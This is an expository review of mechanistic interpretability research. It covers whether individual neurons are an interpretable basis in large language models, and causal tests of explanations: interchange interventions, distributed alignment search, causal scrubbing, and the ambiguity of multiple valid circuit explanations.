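Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay with Cammarata among its authors, tested the case for neurons on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Its neurons have two sets of input weights, g and u. If x is the normalised residual stream, the activation is

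a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

and the neuron adds a times a fixed vector w to the stream. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones, so g acts as a gate. If g · x is 3, then a is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and about −5.7 when u · x is −2. The neuron then writes w with opposite signs, which is why it can have two poles with different jobs.

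For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They ranked neurons by strength and did not search for a set that gives a low loss, so the small rise cannot result from an optimiser exploiting effects that cancel out, as it could in Drori's pruned models.

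But a rise of 2.9% isn't necessarily small. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of 4.8% was equivalent to losing about 73% of the training compute. The weak activations may therefore contain much of what the model has learned.

Tigges and colleagues then studied what the strong activations do. They traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons it affected, and called the result a subcircuit. They clustered each neuron's subcircuits into "modes", each meant to represent one computational function. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. For example, one neuron mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

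Their analysis includes random directions as baselines. These baselines matter because a clustering method always finds clusters. If the subcircuits of a random direction fell into equally few modes, the result would give no reason to prefer neurons to other directions.

The researchers tested whether people could use the descriptions by having AI agents run experiments on each neuron and summarise its behaviour in words. A judge model that saw only the summary could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since almost any passage about Colorado differs from random text. In a harder test, a model used the summary to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers inserted the predictions into the network. This reversed 73% of the recoverable increase in loss from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation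 raised the loss by 10 units and at most 8 could be recovered, the predictions would recover about 5.8. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

### Modes are also an abstraction

Describing a neuron by its modes goes beyond reading the network's own parts. The neuron adds the same vector w in every mode, apart from its strength and sign, so later layers can distinguish the modes only by what else is in the residual stream. The number of modes depends on which activations count as strong, which connections belong to a subcircuit, and how similar two subcircuits must be to be grouped together. Shafran and colleagues had to make a similar choice about how many regions to use. But the neuron itself doesn't depend on these choices, and researchers can ablate it in the original network without introducing a transcoder's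 reconstruction error.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by these inputs, but only one if judged by its output, because in both cases it promotes the word "John". When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the output, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They could have missed some concepts, because they read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, which mostly finds concepts that fit into one token.

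A high score for a neuron's description doesn't show that the neuron responds to only one kind of thing, either. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons of Gemma 3 270M into subunits. One of these neurons responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet the whole neuron had an automated interpretability score of 0.93. The method divided it into 24 subunits, some of them much more specific. This is one neuron in a small model, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate for a model more than 100 times larger.

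### How many neurons does a model need?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and counted how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also grew in the three other families of dense models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

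The original figure also leaves out an expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not ablate. When inneratom-ai included this expert, the share of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%, or 12% if all the active neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not checked whether this holds in Qwen3.6 and doesn't assume it does. A study of the 90% estimate itself is planned.

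These counts cover everything the model does at a token, and a single prediction may depend on far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. In one case from *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), six neurons, plus four that are always on, could replace the whole MLP computation of six layers with little change to the prediction. The same method left many prompts unexplained, either because it missed the relevant neurons or because no small group was responsible.

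Another criticism concerns the text used to get the results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most useful for unexpected behaviour, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, random words and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The agents succeeded in writing text that activates neurons unusually strongly, which suggests that the descriptions hold somewhat beyond ordinary documents. But the agents were looking for inputs that fit a description, while an investigator would worry about inputs that activate a neuron for a reason the description omits.

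Neurons can be useful even if their descriptions are incomplete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text without training. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

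## Causal tests, and why several descriptions can pass them

Steering a model with a neuron shows that the neuron can affect the output, but not that a description of its role is correct. A stricter test is to use the description to predict what an intervention will do, then check whether the network does it. The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, to guard against plausible explanations that are unrelated to a model's inner workings.

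### Swapping a sum

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates the theory with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network gets every sum right, and we think it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. On the input (1, 1, 5), S is 2 and the answer is 7. On (2, 3, 4), S is 5 and the answer is 9. If we replace S in the first calculation with its value from the second, the algorithm gives 5 + 5 = 10, which isn't the correct sum for either input. To test the network in the same way, we record the activation that we think holds S on (2, 3, 4) and insert it while the network processes (1, 1, 5). If we are right about S, the output will be 10.

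Suppose instead that one neuron holds a and another holds b + c. This network also gets every sum right, so ordinary sums would not reveal that the description is wrong. The copying test does, because copying the first neuron gives 2 + 6 = 8 and copying the second gives 1 + 7 = 8.

A swap like this is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with a predicted output for each swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

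For the general definition, let τ translate a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω(i) be the algorithm's counterpart of an intervention i on the network. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

τ(the network's state under i) = the algorithm's state under ω(i)

for every i that has a counterpart. In other words, intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. The condition for merging the states of a Markov chain has the same form, but it covers only what the system does when nobody interferes.

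In the standard version, each variable also has its own group of neurons, and the groups do not overlap. Geiger and colleagues show that such an abstraction combines three operations: ignoring some of the network's variables, joining several variables into one, and merging some of a variable's values. Circuits rely mainly on ignoring variables, and quotients rely mainly on merging values.

Nobody can test every intervention on a real network. Researchers usually insert only activations that real inputs produce, and compare only the outputs.

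### Learning where a variable is

A variable may be spread over several neurons. Suppose the adding network has two neurons,

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c

h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c,

and outputs 1.4h₂ − 0.2h₁, which always equals S + c. Copying h₁ from (2, 3, 4) into (1, 1, 5) gives 6.48, and copying h₂ gives 9.52. But 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals S, and −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ equals c. Replacing the first combination while keeping the second gives 10.

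Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Feucht and colleagues used to find sums in Llama, learns such combinations by gradient descent. If h_b is the activation on the input being changed and h_s the activation on the source of the new value, then the formula in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) becomes, for a single variable,

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s).

R is a learned rotation. P₁ keeps k of the rotated coordinates and sets the rest to zero, while P₀ zeroes those k and keeps the rest. Training adjusts R, with the network's weights fixed, until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

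*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and tried it on a language model fine-tuned for a task that depends on whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The proposed algorithm had a yes-or-no variable for this relation, and DAS found a subspace for it with an interchange accuracy of 100%. The researchers had to choose k, the size of the subspace, by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, changed the method so that it learns the size.

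Learning the subspace makes the search practical, but it also makes success weaker evidence about how the model works. Even a single direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream has 4,095 adjustable numbers, and training can set them to any values that make the swaps work, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, we change a variable's value and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that replaces activations but keeps the variables' values the same, so the output should not change. When the adding network processes (1, 1, 5), we can take the activation for S from (2, 0, 9), where S is also 2, and the activation for c from (8, 3, 5), where c is also 5. Any activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from a random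 input. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 7. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements in the same run, so errors in different parts of the hypothesis can add up.

Redwood Research applied the test to induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, on text where induction often helps. The model's loss was 0.160, and feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised it to 0.213. A hypothesis scores 100% if the scrubbed model recovers all of this difference. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* gives the scores for scrubbing the inputs to the heads' queries, keys and values, first separately and then together:

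| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple induction circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also allows for heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

By this measure, the simple circuit, which is close to the one Elhage and colleagues described, accounts for only about a third of what the induction heads contribute. The refined versions account for much more, but they mainly specify which tokens and paths matter, with less detail on what the heads compute from them.

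Scrubbing cannot show which of two features a model uses if they always occur together in the data, because inputs that agree on one also agree on the other. It can also make an incomplete explanation look better than it is. For example, an explanation that ignores heads that work against a behaviour, like the negative name movers in GPT-2, can seem to account for more of that behaviour than it does.

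One author later commented that the main contribution had been negative results, and that these led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Another commenter had tested the published account of modular addition in a similar way and found that it held up quite well.

### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

A perfect score is weaker evidence for an explanation if many other explanations can get one too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether many can, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

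The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then labelled the neurons in each of these circuits with logic gates that fit their activations. Each circuit had 536 such labellings on average, for a total of about 45,500. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

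One neuron can have two labels. Suppose a neuron has two binary inputs and its activation is the number of inputs that are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we treat activations above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we raise the threshold to 1.5. "Counts the ones" would describe it better than either label, so some of the ambiguity may come from treating the activation as true or false.

The test for circuits was also lenient, because it required only that a circuit work alone. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues also required a circuit to keep matching the network when both lost the same parts. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed the interchange test, but XOR has only four different inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong placement had few chances to fail.

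Larger networks had far more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, which suggests that models with many tasks may be less ambiguous. But the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Selecting for the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

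In large models, more than one of the competing circuits may be real. Barez and colleagues point out that many behaviours depend on redundant pathways, which makes it hard to show that any one circuit is strictly necessary.

### Any network, any algorithm

The ambiguity becomes complete if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network, provided that:

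- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- no layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps between activations that real inputs produce. Roughly, it holds because each input produces a different activation. A complicated enough map can therefore determine which inputs were used in a swap and turn the result into an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

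The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely loses no information if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, because the final layer may make some tokens impossible to predict, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof does not show that training can find such a map, so the researchers tested this on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They used a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2, in which the model chooses a name. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy was 100% even in untrained models of every size. These untrained models cannot do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption.

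Rotations, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy in the largest model only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task. This suggests that rotations detected something the model had learned, although they sometimes scored higher than the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument.

### Connections that the network does not use

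Restricting the map to rotations avoids this theorem, but a rotation can also connect things that the network keeps apart. Suppose the adding network's two neurons are

h₁ = a + b + c

h₂ = a + b − c,

and its output is simply h₁. Nothing depends on h₂. But (h₁ + h₂)/2 equals S, and (h₁ − h₂)/2 equals c, so we can swap S as before and get 10. The test succeeds for every pair of inputs. It uses h₂ to find out what S is, and h₁ to change the answer. If we delete h₂, the network still gets every sum right, but no swap can isolate S any more.

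Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that this kind of problem occurs in language models. They call a feature parasitic if it combines a direction that separates inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

Their clearest example is a deliberately absurd rule that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The language model Pythia-1b does not follow this rule. The researchers nevertheless learned a map, and using it to swap the subject's gender strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. A rotation alone had a weaker effect.

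A small example shows what the extra transformation adds. Suppose each prompt is a point (x, y), where x is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the verb is plural if y is above 0. Both prompts have y = −1, so both take a singular verb. If we replace the "man" prompt's coordinate along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the "woman" prompt's, the "man" prompt moves from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which is on the boundary. No rotation moves it further towards the plural region. With the extra transformation, we can instead replace its value of x + y/4 and keep 4x − y fixed, which moves it to (0, 3), well inside the plural region.

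Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and the inputs form tight enough groups relative to their distance from the boundary. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

The model's ordinary output contradicts the rule about gender, so nobody would believe it. The second case is more worrying because it concerns a hypothesis from the MIB benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable for the carried 1. If so, replacing that variable's value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, and the more flexible map succeeded, but apparently by combining unrelated directions. One direction separated problems with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular one changed the answer by 10.

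The researchers then removed both dimensions. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore hardly needed the supposed carry variable. Other parts of the model could have compensated for the loss, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

### Restricting the map and holding out cases

Restricting the map rules out the most extreme failures, such as the perfect scores on untrained models, but it requires an assumption about how networks encode information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think a feature is linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, calls on researchers to disclose such assumptions.

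*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works out which changes of representation are certain to preserve an abstraction. It takes the abstraction and its blocks of activations as given, so its results cannot show that the original abstraction was spurious.

Another reply is to test the map on swaps it did not see during training, which prevents it from passing by memorising individual cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's interchange accuracy was low. However, the maps in *Parasite Features* worked on held-out test sets. A map can use the connection between gender and verb number in new sentences as easily as in old ones, so testing it on more examples of the same kind would not reveal that it does.

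Tests are more useful when the competing descriptions predict different results. If a network uses a variable, removing it should usually do some harm, but removing the carry variable did not. Another test is to check where ordinary prompts lie. For real subject-verb agreement, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that prompts with singular or plural subjects were already in the region that produces matching verbs. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

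Researchers who can train the network themselves don't have to search for a map. In interchange intervention training, which Stanford AI Lab describes, they choose in advance which activation should hold S and train the network to give the right answers after swaps. This makes the chosen activation behave like S on the swaps used in training, but the method does not help explain a model that someone else has already trained.

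### Checking every step

Interchange accuracy compares only the outputs, so an explanation can pass even if its intermediate steps are wrong. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose conditions that also cover the steps. They use one function to translate activations into the explanation's symbols and another to turn the symbols back into activations. For some small error rate ε, each of the following must hold on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

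1. Running the explanation from the start gives the same symbols as translating the network's activations, at every step.
2. Each single step of the explanation gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's translated activations.
3. The output stays the same if the explanation replaces all of the network's steps up to any given point.
4. The output stays the same if the explanation replaces any single step.

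The second and fourth conditions are not enough because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, every step looks good by itself, but the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 20% of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' tests on modular addition covered single components but not this accumulation. They applied their conditions to that analysis and to a new one, of a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas with up to five variables can be true. According to their explanation, the model first parses the clauses and then tests assignments of true and false to the variables. They report that both explanations satisfy the conditions.

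This approach rules out more than output tests do, because it rejects an explanation that reaches the right answer through the wrong intermediate values. But Palumbo and colleagues say that their conditions may not be sufficient, and they are insufficient for the adding network with the unused neuron. We can translate its two activations into S and c and back without error, and all four conditions hold, even though the network never uses h₂. Ablating h₂ would show that the network doesn't use it. Adversarial ablations like those in parameter decomposition should also show that h₂'s weights are unneeded.

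### Accepting several explanations

If an explanation only has to be useful, it may not matter that other explanations pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues discuss this position, which came up in an earlier dispute about DAS. Researchers had shown that DAS can use pathways that are normally inactive. Defenders of DAS replied, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. This is a good reply for someone who wants to change the model's answers, but it is less helpful for learning what the model will do without the intervention, because the swap may create the connection it seems to reveal.

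*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) instead proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva estimate this without writing down either explanation. For each of two networks, they create variants by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if this happens half the time and 0 if it always happens.

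Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers they had programmed to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The transformers used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 across all pairs of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method therefore distinguished sorting from counting and also detected finer differences between the algorithms.

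They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on the task of choosing a name. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia. If such scores are reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But the method requires specifying which parts lie outside the circuit, and they took this information from the earlier studies, so any mistake in those circuits could affect the scores.

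Treating equivalent explanations as one would also reduce the number of competing explanations if many of them differ only in wording, but real disagreements would remain. The two labels for the neuron that counts ones both fit its activations, but they are not equivalent, because a network can contain an OR gate without an AND gate.
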